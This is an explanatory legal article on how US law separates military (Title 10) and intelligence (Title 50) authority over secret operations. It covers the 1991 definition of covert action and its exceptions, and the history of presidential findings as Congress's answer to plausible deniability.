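# Title 10, Title 50 and presidential findings for covert action

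## The two legal titles, and who runs and oversees secret operations

Title 10 and Title 50 of the United States Code contain most of the federal statutes on what the American government may do in secret abroad. Title 10 concerns the armed forces. Title 50 includes the law on the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the other intelligence agencies, as well as the rules for covert action, which is government activity meant to influence conditions in another country while keeping the American role hidden. Before a covert action can begin, the President must sign a written determination, called a finding, and the executive branch must report it to members of Congress. Most secret military operations need no finding. Soldiers and intelligence officers often do similar work, sometimes side by side, so it matters a good deal which rules apply. Government lawyers were arguing over that well before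 the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### What a title is, and what people mean by one

The United States Code arranges the country's general and permanent laws under 54 subject headings, called titles, on a plan that Congress adopted in 1926, according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features*. Congress has since enacted 27 of the titles, including Title 10, as statutes in their own right. The others, including Title 50, are compilations. The Code's editors, who work for the House of Representatives, take sections from many separate acts and put them together, renumbering them. Title 50's sections on the CIA come from the National Security Act of 1947, and the editors have renumbered them without changing what the law means.

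Title 50, headed "War and National Defense", covers much more than intelligence. It includes the War Powers Resolution of 1973, by which Congress tried to limit the President's power to send troops into hostilities, and the authorization of military force that Congress passed in 2001. A general who relies on either one is, strictly speaking, relying on Title 50. The military also doesn't draw all its power from statutes. DeVine (2022) recounts in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a Congressional Research Service report, that some lawyers point to Article II of the Constitution, which makes the President commander in chief.

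When an official calls something "a Title 50 operation", the term may refer, according to DeVine, to how the executive branch makes the decision, who commands, what the law permits and forbids, which budget pays, and which committees of Congress oversee the result. The legal part is usually called "authorities", meaning powers that a statute grants or a superior delegates. Before carrying out an activity, a commander must establish that he holds an authority to use his people and money for it.

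The terms "Title 10 authority" and "Title 50 authority" are used loosely, which causes confusion. In *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, Wall (2011) describes a law school panel at which three experts were asked what the terms mean. A former head of the Navy talked about the line between covert and overt, and a former CIA lawyer talked about the proper roles of soldiers and spies. A former Justice Department lawyer said that military lawyers who advise special operations forces are often confused about the legal basis for what those forces do. Wall, a former senior legal adviser to a special operations command, thinks that much of the dispute is about policy and competition between agencies. Some officers fear that the military's reputation will suffer if troops take up espionage, and some at the CIA fear that the Pentagon's much larger force of human-intelligence collectors will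 crowd them out. These concerns may be valid, but they don't show that anyone lacks the legal authority to act.

The idea that military and intelligence activity are separate is also fairly recent. During the Second World War, the Office of Strategic Services, a military organization, did the full range of intelligence work. President Truman created a civilian successor in 1946, and Congress turned it into the CIA the following year. Over the Cold War, the CIA became the main agency for both human spying and covert action. Chesney (2012), in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*, argues that a line between military and intelligence activity came to seem meaningful only then. He thinks the line was always tenuous and was already blurring by the early 1980s.

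### One Secretary, both titles

The Secretary of Defense's role under both titles is the best evidence that they are not strictly separate. Title 10 gives the Secretary "authority, direction and control" over the whole Department of Defense. Title 50 gives the Secretary duties toward the department's intelligence agencies. For example, the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Defense pertaining to National Intelligence Program* requires the Secretary, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, to ensure that those agencies have adequate budgets.

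The government has 18 intelligence organizations, officially called the intelligence community. About half belong to the Defense Department: the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications; the agencies that run spy satellites and analyze their images; the Defense Intelligence Agency; and the intelligence arms of the military services. Wall cites a 2010 press estimate that the department controlled about 80 percent of all intelligence spending.

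The two lines of authority overlap at the NSA, whose director answers to both the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. The agency's interceptions serve both civilian policymakers and military commanders. The Secretary recommends a candidate to lead the agency, but cannot send that recommendation to the President unless the Director of National Intelligence concurs. Both arrangements come from *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which divides up the work of the intelligence agencies.

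Similarly, the National Intelligence Program, the budget for intelligence that serves the government as a whole, funds Defense Department agencies as well as the CIA. It excludes what the military services spend to gather intelligence solely for their own tactical operations. Because this exclusion depends on the purpose of the spending, the same kind of activity can fall inside or outside the program.

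Wall concludes that the titles create "mutually supporting, not mutually exclusive, authorities", which seems right as a reading of the statutes. General Michael Hayden made the same point about operations at his 2006 confirmation hearing to lead the CIA, saying that what the military does under Title 10 and the CIA does under Title 50 may be "indistinguishable to the naked eye". Military and CIA personnel get their orders from different sources.

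### Two chains of command

The U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions set the military chain of command. Unless the President directs otherwise, it runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and from the Secretary to the commander of a combatant command. A combatant command, such as U.S. Central Command, is a headquarters with a broad, continuing mission and forces from several services. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Army, Navy and Air Force departments recruit, train and equip troops and hand them over to the combatant commands, but do not run operations themselves.

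The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who speaks for the combatant commanders in Washington, is outside this chain of command. The President may pass orders through the Chairman, and the Secretary may ask the Chairman to oversee the commands' activities, but neither gives the Chairman any power to command. An operation starts when the Secretary issues an execute order on the President's authority. In Wall's view, an operation is military if troops carry it out under military command and under such an order, however much it resembles spying.

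The CIA has a shorter chain of command. The President appoints its director with the Senate's consent, and under the U.S. Code's *Central Intelligence Agency* provisions the director reports on the agency's activities to the Director of National Intelligence, an office Congress created in 2004. The President, however, makes the decisions on covert action. The National Security Council, the President's forum for foreign and defense policy, considers each proposal and sends the President a recommendation that includes all dissents. It also reviews existing programs, but may not carry out covert action itself. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the programs and advises on them. *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reported critics' charge that President Trump is dismantling much of what the government built after the 2001 attacks. By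 October, the current Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, was undoing the work of his last two predecessors, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026).

Executive Order 12333 is also the document that makes covert action the CIA's job. President Reagan signed it in December 1981. The original text did not contain the term "covert action" at all, as the Federation of American Scientists, in *a new eo*, noted when President George W. Bush revised the order in 2008. In the revised version the CIA director conducts the covert actions that the President approves, and no other agency may conduct one, with these exceptions:

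- The armed forces may do so in a war that Congress has declared.
- They may also do so during any period that a presidential report to Congress under the War Powers Resolution covers.
- Any other agency may do so if the President determines that it is more likely to achieve a particular objective.

The last exception is wide because it depends on the President's judgment. The CIA's near-monopoly is therefore presidential policy. The statute on findings applies to covert action by any department, agency or entity of the government, so Congress plainly foresaw that others might be involved. A President can also amend the executive order without Congress, and nobody can enforce it in court because its final section rules that out.

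A single operation can involve both chains of command. In May 2011 Navy SEALs from Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the military headquarters for the most sensitive special operations units, killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, said on television that this was a "Title 50" operation which the President had commanded through him. He added that "the real commander" was Vice Admiral William McRaven, the head of JSOC, who directed the raid. The military chain of command applies "unless otherwise directed by the President," which leaves room for such an arrangement.

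### Covert, clandestine and overt

In ordinary speech "covert" and "clandestine" both mean secret. National security lawyers use them for different kinds of concealment.

In a covert action, the government hides its own role. The effects can be visible, and usually have to be for the action to influence anything. When the CIA organized the overthrow of Iran's elected government in 1953, people could see that the government had fallen, but Washington wanted to conceal who had arranged it.

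In a clandestine operation, the government hides the operation itself. For example, a team secretly watching a facility in hostile territory has failed if the people inside notice it, whether or not the government would admit to sending it. DeVine contrasts this tactical concealment of an activity with the strategic concealment of its sponsor. Clandestine work often involves collecting information and does not need a finding, although Congress may still have a right to hear about it.

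An overt operation is one that the government acknowledges. For example, American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and brought him to New York to face criminal charges, which made the American role clear. Overt operations can still depend on secrecy before they begin.

The categories partly overlap. A covert action normally includes clandestine steps, such as secret meetings and hidden payments. The military can carry out an operation in which both the activity and the American role are secret, but the law may not count it as covert action. Much of the dispute over the two titles concerns these military operations.

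### The committees

For most of the CIA's first three decades, Congress asked few questions. DeVine repeats a common description of the period as one of "benign neglect", and in 1953 no committee had the task of overseeing intelligence. That changed after newspapers exposed CIA surveillance of antiwar activists at home. Two temporary committees, under Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike, investigated the agencies in 1975. Congress then set up the permanent Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976 and House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in 1977. These two are the intelligence committees that receive findings.

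The defense committees are older and larger than the intelligence committees. In each chamber, they consist of the armed services committee, which writes military policy into law, and the appropriators who control the defense budget. They receive reports on military operations, however secret. A few legislators sit on both kinds of committee because the rules reserve seats on the intelligence committees for members of the defense committees.

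A third group, the Gang of Eight, consists of the four party leaders in Congress (two from each chamber) plus the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. In some especially sensitive cases, the President may limit a report to these eight people.

Wall regards this committee structure as the real Title 10–Title 50 problem. He argues that the executive branch's powers fit together well enough, and that the confusion comes from intelligence committees claiming jurisdiction over military operations just because they are secret. He wants Congress to modernize its oversight. Chesney, a law professor, agrees that the categories no longer match what people do in the field. But he worries that as military and intelligence work converge, a growing number of very sensitive operations, including killings that the government does not acknowledge, may need neither the President's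 approval nor a report to Congress. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Wall may well be right that the Pentagon has legal power to act, but that would not settle who should be told about its operations.

### Why the label matters

If an American team secretly sabotages a foreign port, the rules depend on whether the sabotage is a covert action or a military operation. If it is a covert action, the President must sign a finding before any agency spends money on it. The intelligence committees will generally learn of it in advance, and the government may plan from the start to deny any part in it. If it is a military operation, the Secretary of Defense can start it with an execute order. Chesney finds that the law does not require even the Secretary's specific approval when the sabotage supports hostilities already in progress. The defense committees will usually hear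 of it after it has begun, often in a briefing on a larger campaign. The government never has to admit to the sabotage itself, but it is supposed to acknowledge its role in the wider operation that the sabotage supports.

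## What the law counts as covert action, and the exception for traditional military activities

Congress first defined covert action in a statute in 1991. The earlier law, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, applied only to the CIA and, read literally, required a finding for all of its operations abroad except those meant solely to gather intelligence. Senator David Boren, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in the debate on the new law that both branches had largely ignored this wording because it was unworkable. As a result, he said, a covert action was "whatever it has become over time" (Congressional Record, *Intelligence Authorization Act*, 1991).

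The 1991 act defines covert action broadly, with four exceptions. One of them, for "traditional diplomatic or military activities", lets the armed forces do a great deal in secret without a finding. The act does not define that phrase, so lawyers consult the congressional committee reports explaining the bill to find out what Congress meant.

### The definition

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as United States government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".

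Any agency's activity can qualify as covert action. The conferees, the members of both chambers who settled the law's final text, wanted lawyers to judge each agency's part in an operation separately. If the Army conducts an operation that isn't a covert action, and the CIA supports it in ways that nobody can trace to Washington, the CIA's part may still be a covert action, according to the conferees' explanation in the Congressional Record.

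To count as covert action, an activity must aim at influence. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) gives the longest account of this requirement. The committee lists paramilitary operations, propaganda, political action and election support as activities already understood to be covert action. A failed attempt still counts because the definition concerns the activity's purpose. The committee left out Executive Order 12333's requirement that the activity support foreign policy objectives. It reasoned that almost any covert operation abroad would do so, and that earlier administrations had caused confusion by arguing that defense policy was separate from foreign policy.

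To count as covert action, an activity must be meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. This requirement excludes very little, since it is hard to think of an operation worth hiding that would affect none of the three. It does exclude pure observation, such as watching a harbor, because that changes nothing there.

The last element, the intention to hide the American role, causes most of the difficulty. It depends on what the government intends when it acts. A raid that officials keep secret beforehand but plan to announce afterwards is not a covert action. Deception does not make an acknowledged activity covert either. A Navy exercise held under the American flag is not covert action even if the Navy misleads everyone about what the ships can do in order to change an adversary's military plans, because nobody is hiding whose ships they are.

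An open secret is harder to place. If officials expect the whole world to work out who was responsible but plan to refuse comment, they intend their role to be unacknowledged but not hidden. On the plain words, the activity then seems to fall outside the definition. The conferees wrote that the definition does not apply unless the government intends to leave its involvement unacknowledged. An open secret meets that condition, so their statement doesn't settle the matter.

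The enacted definition also differs slightly from the one in a 1990 bill that President George H. W. Bush refused to sign. The earlier bill covered activities in which the American role was "not intended to be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The enacted version requires the government to intend that its role will not be apparent or acknowledged. A government that hasn't decided whether to acknowledge its role doesn't yet intend to do so, so the earlier wording would cover the activity. The enacted wording arguably would not, because the government doesn't intend to hide its role either. The conferees kept using the older phrasing in their explanation, so they may not have meant much by the change.

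### The four exceptions

An activity can meet the definition of covert action and still need no finding if it falls under one of four exceptions. Three of them use the word "traditional", which the Senate Intelligence Committee took to mean customary practice. An agency must keep to the customary purpose, but it does not need an exact precedent for each technique.

The first exception covers several routine intelligence and military activities, including any activity whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. The 1974 law had exempted only activities with that sole purpose, but the committee found no sign that the CIA or Congress had ever applied so strict a rule. For example, a long relationship with a friendly foreign spy service may have some influence on events, but nobody had treated it as covert action. The committee added that it was not inviting anyone to design operations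 around the new wording.

The same exception covers traditional counterintelligence, such as running double agents or exposing a hostile service's spies. Such operations can affect what a foreign government believes about American forces, and even its military plans. But the conferees considered them covert action if they were meant to cause major changes in that government's defense policy or provoke a significant military response. The exception also covers traditional measures to keep operations secure, such as camouflage or misleading radio messages, and administrative activities such as paying and housing American employees overseas, including people who could carry out covert actions.

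The second exception is for traditional diplomatic or military activities and routine support to them. Diplomats may pass messages secretly and use private citizens as go-betweens. But the committee refused to count the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran as diplomacy, because of the means involved, such as financial transactions. Routine support to diplomacy is minor help, such as the CIA lending a safe house for a meeting with foreign officials.

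The third exception covers traditional law enforcement by law enforcement agencies and routine support for that work. FBI agents may work with foreign police to arrest a fugitive, and American drug agents may help destroy a crop with the host government's consent. The exception does not cover an agency that secretly disrupts a criminal group abroad without the host government's consent and by means that no law authorizes.

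Finally, one agency may give routine support to another's overt activities abroad. The committee gave the example of an intelligence agency lending equipment, and warned that no form of routine support must become a "backdoor" for covert action. Support that is itself a separate effort to influence events secretly needs a finding.

### The test for traditional military activities

The Senate committee thought that traditional military activities include "almost every use of uniformed military forces". Beyond ordinary war, it counted operations such as rescuing hostages, helping to seize a known terrorist abroad and supporting counternarcotics operations, so long as the United States intends to acknowledge its sponsorship when the operation takes place.

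That leaves the activities that the military does not mean to acknowledge. For these the conferees set out conditions, and all of them must hold:

- Military personnel carry out the activity under the direction and control of a United States military commander.
- The activity relates to hostilities involving American forces, which are either ongoing or "anticipated".
- The American role in the overall operation is apparent, or the government will acknowledge it publicly, even if it never admits to the activity itself.

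The conferees used "anticipated" in a technical sense that requires more than expecting a war. The "National Command Authorities", a term for the President and the Secretary of Defense, must have given approval "for the activities and for operational planning for hostilities". That approval must cover both the secret activity and planning for the fighting it would support. In Chesney's reading, the Secretary's approval alone is enough. DeVine reprints the passage with "and or" in place of "and for", which might suggest that approving either the activity or the planning is enough, so the wording is worth checking in the original.

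Hostilities can legally count as "anticipated" without being close or even likely. Armed forces plan for many wars that never happen, and hostilities in any of them count once the President or the Secretary has approved both the secret activity and planning for that war. Chesney calls this "a sweeping set of circumstances", which seems fair.

The 1990 version of the test, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on S. 2834* (1990), was narrower. It required the unacknowledged activity to "immediately precede" a military operation or take place during it. Planting explosives the night before an invasion would have passed, but planting them eight months ahead probably would not have. The earlier planting can pass the 1991 test if the approvals are in place. In July 1991 the conferees added one small restriction. They changed the Senate committee's wording from "preceding" hostilities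 to "preceding and related to" hostilities, so an activity must also have some connection with the hostilities it precedes.

### Routine support and other support

Secret preparation done before anyone has approved planning for hostilities does not need a presidential finding if it counts as routine support to a possible military operation that the United States would acknowledge. The Senate committee considered support routine if Americans acted on their own, without enlisting foreigners who knew about the activity. For example, they could hide radios or weapons where the operation might take place, obtain currency and documents, or rent a house from an owner who did not know who they were.

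The committee regarded these activities as more than routine:

- secretly recruiting or training foreigners with access to the target country to support American forces;
- secretly influencing people in the target country to take certain actions if an operation occurs;
- trying to sway public opinion there while concealing American sponsorship;
- secretly influencing officials of a third country without their government's knowledge or approval.

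According to the committee's 1990 report, which DeVine quotes, when an agency starts to recruit or influence foreigners, the risks grow until they raise a substantial policy issue, and the activity begins to be a covert effort to influence events in its own right. This is sensible, because a recruited colonel may be caught and shot, or act before Washington is ready, while a buried radio commits the United States to very little.

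The list matters mainly when an activity fails the test for traditional military activities, so it has less effect than it appears to. Once the President or the Secretary has approved the planning and the recruitment, and a military commander is in charge, an officer who recruits that colonel can claim to be conducting a traditional military activity and need not argue that the work is routine support. By giving "anticipated" a wider meaning in 1991, the committees therefore also narrowed the range of cases in which the list applies.

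The Defense Department does not use the category of "other-than-routine" support. DeVine reports that it classes such work as "operational preparation of the environment", meaning activities that set the conditions for a later mission, and treats this as a kind of traditional military activity. The House intelligence committee complained in 2009 that the department applied the label where there was only the "slightest nexus" to a "theoretical, distant military operation", and made a similar complaint in 2016. The committee's main concern was secret intelligence gathering, which would not need a finding under any label, but the department could apply the label just as loosely to activities that would need one.

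### The 1990 veto

Under the bill that Congress passed in October 1990, if an American agency asked another government or a private person to carry out a covert action for the United States, the request itself would count as a covert action. House members had added this provision in conference. The conferees wanted to stop an administration from avoiding presidential approval and congressional oversight by getting another country to do the work.

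The administration had told Congress that Bush would sign the bill, but on November 30, his last day to act, he withheld his signature and it did not become law. Bush (1990), in *Memorandum of Disapproval for the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991*, objected that nobody could tell which conversations with foreign governments would amount to a "request". He argued that American diplomats might hold back in sensitive talks and that foreign governments might avoid some subjects. He also thought that Congress was trying to regulate diplomacy, since an official might have to report to Congress before expressing certain views to a foreign government.

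The chairmen of the two intelligence committees had written to Bush the day before that they did not mean to cover preliminary talks about whether another government was willing or able to help, so the disagreement seems smaller than a veto would suggest. Still, the sentence contained no exception for such talks, so Bush had a point about the drafting. He insisted that he was not looking for a loophole and said that American intelligence services would not ask others to do what Executive Order 12333 forbade them to do themselves. He had also directed that notices to Congress indicate whether a foreign government would participate significantly.

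Bush also thought that the conferees' explanation of how quickly he must notify Congress went back on an agreement, and he wanted no change in how covert action was understood with respect to "the historic missions of the armed forces". The second objection helps explain the broader military test, because after the veto the Senate committee held talks with the administration and then revised its explanation.

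In June 1991 the Senate dropped the word "request" from its language on third parties. Its new definition covered third parties acting on the government's behalf and under its control. The committee explained that control exists if Americans directly involved in the covert action give the third party direction and assistance, or if an agency provides significant money or material for it. The administration wanted only these circumstances to count as control. Boren thought there could be others, and the two sides left the question open.

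The enacted definition contains neither version. It refers only to activities "of the United States Government", and the conferees did not explain why they dropped the Senate's phrase. But they kept a separate rule, also in the 1990 bill, that each finding must specify whether the President contemplates using a third party to fund the covert action, take a significant part in it or carry it out. According to the Senate committee, the finding need not name the third party.

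That rule concerns what goes into a finding, so it has no effect if no finding is necessary. Suppose an American official asks a friendly intelligence service to bring down a government but offers no money, equipment or direction. The request would have been a covert action under the 1990 bill, but it probably isn't one under the 1991 act. In *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991*, Bush (1991) welcomed the removal of "any suggestion" that a request could count as covert action.

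### How much weight the military test can bear

The statute contains none of the conditions that an unacknowledged military activity must meet to qualify for the exception. The exception is worded the same way in the 1990 bill and the 1991 act, but between the two the committees changed their explanation of it from "immediately precede" to "anticipated". It is therefore hard to argue that the test is simply what "traditional military activities" means.

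There are still decent reasons to follow the conferees' explanation. It accompanied the final text, and the House agreed to the conference report by 419 votes to 4, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > House > Vote 228*. The executive branch had also helped shape the test. Senator Frank Murkowski, who negotiated alongside Boren, told the Senate that the committee had resolved the issue of armed forces activities with the Defense Department. He also worried that a future special counsel might use loose language in a committee report to prosecute officials unfairly, so he evidently expected such language to have practical consequences.

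The conferees' explanation, however, was not part of the bill that President Bush signed in August 1991. On signing it, he called the definition of covert action "unnecessary". He said that in deciding whether a military activity was covert action, he would bear in mind the armed forces' historic missions, including to "influence foreign capabilities and intentions" and to prepare for operations. The first of these missions is very close to the statute's description of covert action. A President who regarded it as a traditional military activity wherever it occurred could justify almost anything that had a commander in charge. Bush did not go that far, but he did not adopt the conferees' test either.

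Courts normally decide what a disputed phrase means, but an operation unknown outside the government is unlikely to reach court. The test therefore depends mostly on whether government lawyers are willing to apply it and whether the committees are willing to object when they don't. It is probably best treated as a strong working interpretation. A lawyer can depart from it, but would have to defend doing so to the legislators who authorize the agency's spending. Congress could remove the doubt by putting the test into the statute, as it did in 2018 with a separate rule for secret military operations in cyberspace.

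### Wall's argument and Chesney's

Wall would make the classification much simpler. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The Secretary of Defense has authority under both Title 10 and Title 50, and may lawfully direct secret operations.
2. An operation is military if military commanders control it and the Secretary has issued an execute order for it.
3. A military operation is not an intelligence activity.
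4. Preparing for a military operation is also a military operation.

Wall calls the intelligence committees' attempts to claim oversight of the military's secret preparations "legally and historically unsupportable".

The Secretary's authority is the least controversial part of this argument, and the third premise is the weak one. The definition of covert action depends on purpose and concealment, and it applies to every department, so an operation under military command can meet it. The 1991 act also counts covert actions among the "intelligence activities" that the President must report. A covert action conducted by soldiers is therefore both a military operation and an intelligence activity. That result fits rather well with Wall's own view that the two titles are not mutually exclusive.

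Wall could reply that the exception for traditional military activities takes the operation out of the definition of covert action. That reply works in every case only if command and an execute order are enough to meet the exception. The conferees wrote that they wanted to distinguish activities under a commander's control from other activities, but they made command a necessary condition and added conditions about hostilities and about the U.S. role in the overall operation being open. The Senate committee also considered military units that nobody could identify as American, carrying out an operation that the United States did not intend to acknowledge, and said that this was not a traditional military activity.

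He might instead give the committee reports little weight and rely on history. That position has some basis, because the statute's only adjective is "traditional" and armies have always scouted, deceived and sabotaged before battles. But that history supports exempting preparation for a battle much better than it supports exempting a deniable operation with no battle to follow.

Chesney is more concerned with what the rules are for. They are supposed to make someone accountable, he argues, by requiring the President to approve certain operations and by requiring the executive branch to tell Congress about a wider set. Which rules apply depends on an operation's category, but because military and CIA work has converged, the category is a poor guide to how dangerous an operation is. Chesney also holds that accountability should be in proportion to risk. If the government kills someone in a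 country that has not consented, and does not acknowledge it, the risks are similar whether the CIA or a military unit is responsible. On these premises the present law leaves a gap, and he proposes several repairs:

- The President, or at least the Secretary, should approve every unacknowledged military operation outside a combat zone. Press accounts said that Robert Gates, a former Secretary of Defense, already insisted on this for lethal operations away from the battlefield.
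- The executive branch should report such operations to the armed services committees. In very sensitive cases it could tell only a small group modeled on the Gang of Eight, with four senior committee lawyers added.
- Congress should make clear that every agency must comply with the law of war whenever that law applies, whichever title the agency is acting under.
- Congress should clarify who may conduct cyber operations and who must hear about them.

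Even if soldiers and spies now do similar work, the legal categories may still hold, because a lawyer can ask whether the government intends to acknowledge an operation no matter who carries it out. But that test is not enough to apply the military exception, which also depends on approvals that officials can give themselves and on how broadly they describe the "overall operation". Chesney's own proposals rely on the edge of a combat zone, which may also be hard to locate.

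Chesney's proposals also face a political obstacle. In 2003 the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to extend its oversight to unacknowledged military operations outside countries where the United States had an open combat presence. The Pentagon and both armed services committees fought the change, and it failed. Chesney therefore proposes sending the reports to the armed services committees instead. Congress has since moved partly in this direction. According to DeVine, it created a statutory category of "sensitive military operations" to help it oversee them. The category includes lethal and capture operations outside declared theaters of active armed conflict.

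### Three invented cases

A lawyer can combine the definition and the military test into a series of yes-or-no questions. The lawyer should go through them once for each agency, because the answers may differ for each agency's part.

1. Is this an activity of the United States government? If not, it is not a covert action.
2. Is it meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad? If not, it is not a covert action.
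3. Does the government intend its role to be neither apparent nor acknowledged? If not, it is not a covert action.
4. Is it mainly intelligence collection, administrative work, or traditional counterintelligence, security, diplomacy or law enforcement? If so, it needs no finding.
5. Are military personnel carrying it out under an American military commander? If not, go to question 8.
6. Does it relate to hostilities involving American forces that are ongoing, or for which the President or the Secretary has approved both this activity and operational planning? If not, go to question 8.
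7. Is the American role in the overall operation apparent, or will the government acknowledge it? If so, this is a traditional military activity and needs no finding.
8. Is it routine support to an overt operation or to another exempt activity? If so, it needs no finding. If not, it is a covert action, and the President must sign a finding first.

In one example, the President has approved planning for an invasion that the United States will openly acknowledge. Two months before the landing, troops under the regional commander cut the power to a radar station, which the President has also approved but the government never intends to admit. The sabotage meets the definition of covert action because it is meant to influence military conditions abroad and the American role is hidden. But it needs no finding, because the exception for traditional military activities applies when a military commander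 is in charge, the hostilities are "anticipated" and the United States will acknowledge the wider operation.

Small changes to the facts alter the answer. If nobody with the necessary authority approved the sabotage itself, the hostilities are not "anticipated" in the conferees' sense, and cutting the power is hardly logistical support, so the sabotage would need a finding. If CIA officers bribe a technician at the station to help, their part probably needs a finding, because no military commander controls them and recruiting a foreigner isn't routine. The soldiers' part still does not. The answer is less clear if the President later calls off the invasion. The sabotage presumably remains a traditional military activity, because the government intended to acknowledge the invasion when the sabotage took place, even though there will now be no public operation.

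Secret CIA payments to a foreign opposition party before an election, made through a company that hides their source, are one of the clearest examples of covert action. Party leaders may pass on useful information in return, but collecting it is not the primary purpose of the payments. Calling the payments diplomacy would not exempt them, given the Senate committee's view of the arms sales to Iran.

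Suppose instead that Army officers make the payments under a commander and with the Secretary's approval, in a country that the United States has approved plans to invade. The conferees' conditions then seem to be met, if the payments relate closely enough to the invasion. Most people would still hesitate to call funding a political party a traditional military activity. The best objection is probably that armies do not customarily finance parties, so the payments are not "traditional", which a lawyer who relied only on the conferees' conditions might miss. If an ally makes the payments at America's request, with its own money and under its own direction, the 1991 act probably requires no finding.

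In a hypothetical raid far from any war, a JSOC team without uniforms destroys a weapons laboratory in a country at peace with the United States. The Secretary of Defense has issued an execute order, and the government plans to deny everything. By Wall's criterion, this is a military operation. Under the conferees' test, it is a covert action, because the government will not acknowledge the overall operation and destroying a laboratory is not routine support.

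Now suppose that the laboratory belongs to a terrorist group that American forces are openly fighting on another continent. A government lawyer could argue that the "overall operation" is the whole campaign against the group, which is ongoing and public, so the raid would need no finding. An opposing lawyer would say that the overall operation is only the raid. The conferees did not say how broadly to describe an operation, and in this case the breadth of the description determines whether the President has to sign a finding. The government can avoid the question by treating such a raid as a covert action from the start, as it did with the raid that killed bin Laden.

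## The written presidential finding as an answer to plausible deniability

Before 1974 no statute required the President to approve a covert action. To protect the President, some officials arranged secret operations so that he could credibly deny having approved them, a practice that became known as plausible deniability. The signed finding is Congress's main answer to that practice. Congress first required findings in 1974 and rewrote the requirement in 1991, after the Reagan administration had found several ways around it.

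### Deniability by design

Plausible deniability began as a way to protect the country from embarrassment abroad. In June 1948 the National Security Council directed the CIA, in NSC 10/2, to conduct covert operations, including propaganda, sabotage and help for guerrillas. The council wanted the CIA to plan them so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them" if anyone uncovered them. The wording appears in *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, a note in the State Department's documentary history, *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

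According to George Kennan's summary in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Kennan)*, this directive required the CIA's director to make sure, through representatives of the Secretaries of State and Defense, that operations were consistent with foreign and military policy. By the end of the 1950s a committee of senior officials, the Special Group, was reviewing and approving the CIA's programs, but until 1963 the director chose which projects to send it. The group and its successor approved 163 covert actions under President Kennedy and 142 under President Johnson up to February 1967. But the CIA had several thousand projects from 1961 on, and the committee considered only 14 percent of them individually. The rest were cheap and low-risk.

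For *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), the Senate's Church Committee took more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony from over 75 witnesses. The committee found that American officials had plotted to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, but it could not establish whether any President had approved, because plausible deniability had obscured the record.

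In August 1960, President Eisenhower expressed strong concern about Patrice Lumumba, then the Congo's prime minister, at a meeting of the National Security Council. One staff member believed he had heard the President order an assassination, but other officials' testimony tended to contradict him. Eight days later, CIA director Allen Dulles cabled an officer in the Congo that "in high quarters" Lumumba's "removal" was "an urgent and prime objective". The CIA then sent poison, but nobody used it. Congolese rivals later killed Lumumba, and the Church Committee found no evidence that the United States was involved in his death. The committee thought Dulles had probably taken the President's remarks as authority to kill Lumumba, but it could not say that Eisenhower had meant them that way.

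Ten years later, President Nixon wanted to stop Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile, and told the CIA to encourage a military coup without consulting the 40 Committee, as the Special Group was by then called. On October 15, 1970, Thomas Karamessines, who ran the CIA's covert operations, discussed the plan with Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. Kissinger testified that the White House called off the coup effort that day, but Karamessines testified that it had never really ended. On October 16, CIA headquarters told its officers in Chile that it was "firm and continuing policy" for a coup to overthrow Allende. On October 22, plotters whom the CIA had stopped actively supporting tried to kidnap General René Schneider, the head of the Chilean army, who opposed coups. They shot him, and he died three days later.

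The Church Committee saw two possible explanations for the evidence. Officials might have plotted assassinations without the President's authority, or a President might have authorized them and the system of denial had then hidden his approval, as intended. Either would have left much the same files and conflicting memories.

The committee did not object to using deniability to hide the American role from other countries, which was its original purpose, but it called using it to shield senior officials inside the government "absurd". To shield a President, subordinates had to describe their plans in euphemisms that he could understand but that were too vague for anyone to hold him responsible. The committee thought that this invited misunderstanding, and that officials were more likely to be reckless if they believed nobody would learn of their decisions. The Ford White House pressed the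 committee not to publish, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

### The Hughes-Ryan Amendment

Congress had already passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment by the time the committee reported. The amendment, section 32 of the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1974*, became law on December 30, 1974. Cumming (2006), in the Congressional Research Service report *Covert Action*, attributes it to revelations about covert military operations in Southeast Asia and other intelligence activities.

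The amendment barred the CIA from spending appropriated funds on operations abroad, other than pure intelligence gathering, until the President had found that "each such operation is important to the national security of the United States". He also had to report each operation to committees of Congress. A body like the 40 Committee could still advise him, but it could no longer decide for him.

The amendment, however, bound only the CIA, so another part of the government could run an operation without a finding. It did not apply during military operations under a declaration of war or the War Powers Resolution. It also did not require the President to put a finding in writing. He could make one by telling an aide that the operation was important, and an investigator who later wanted to know what he had approved would again depend on people's memories.

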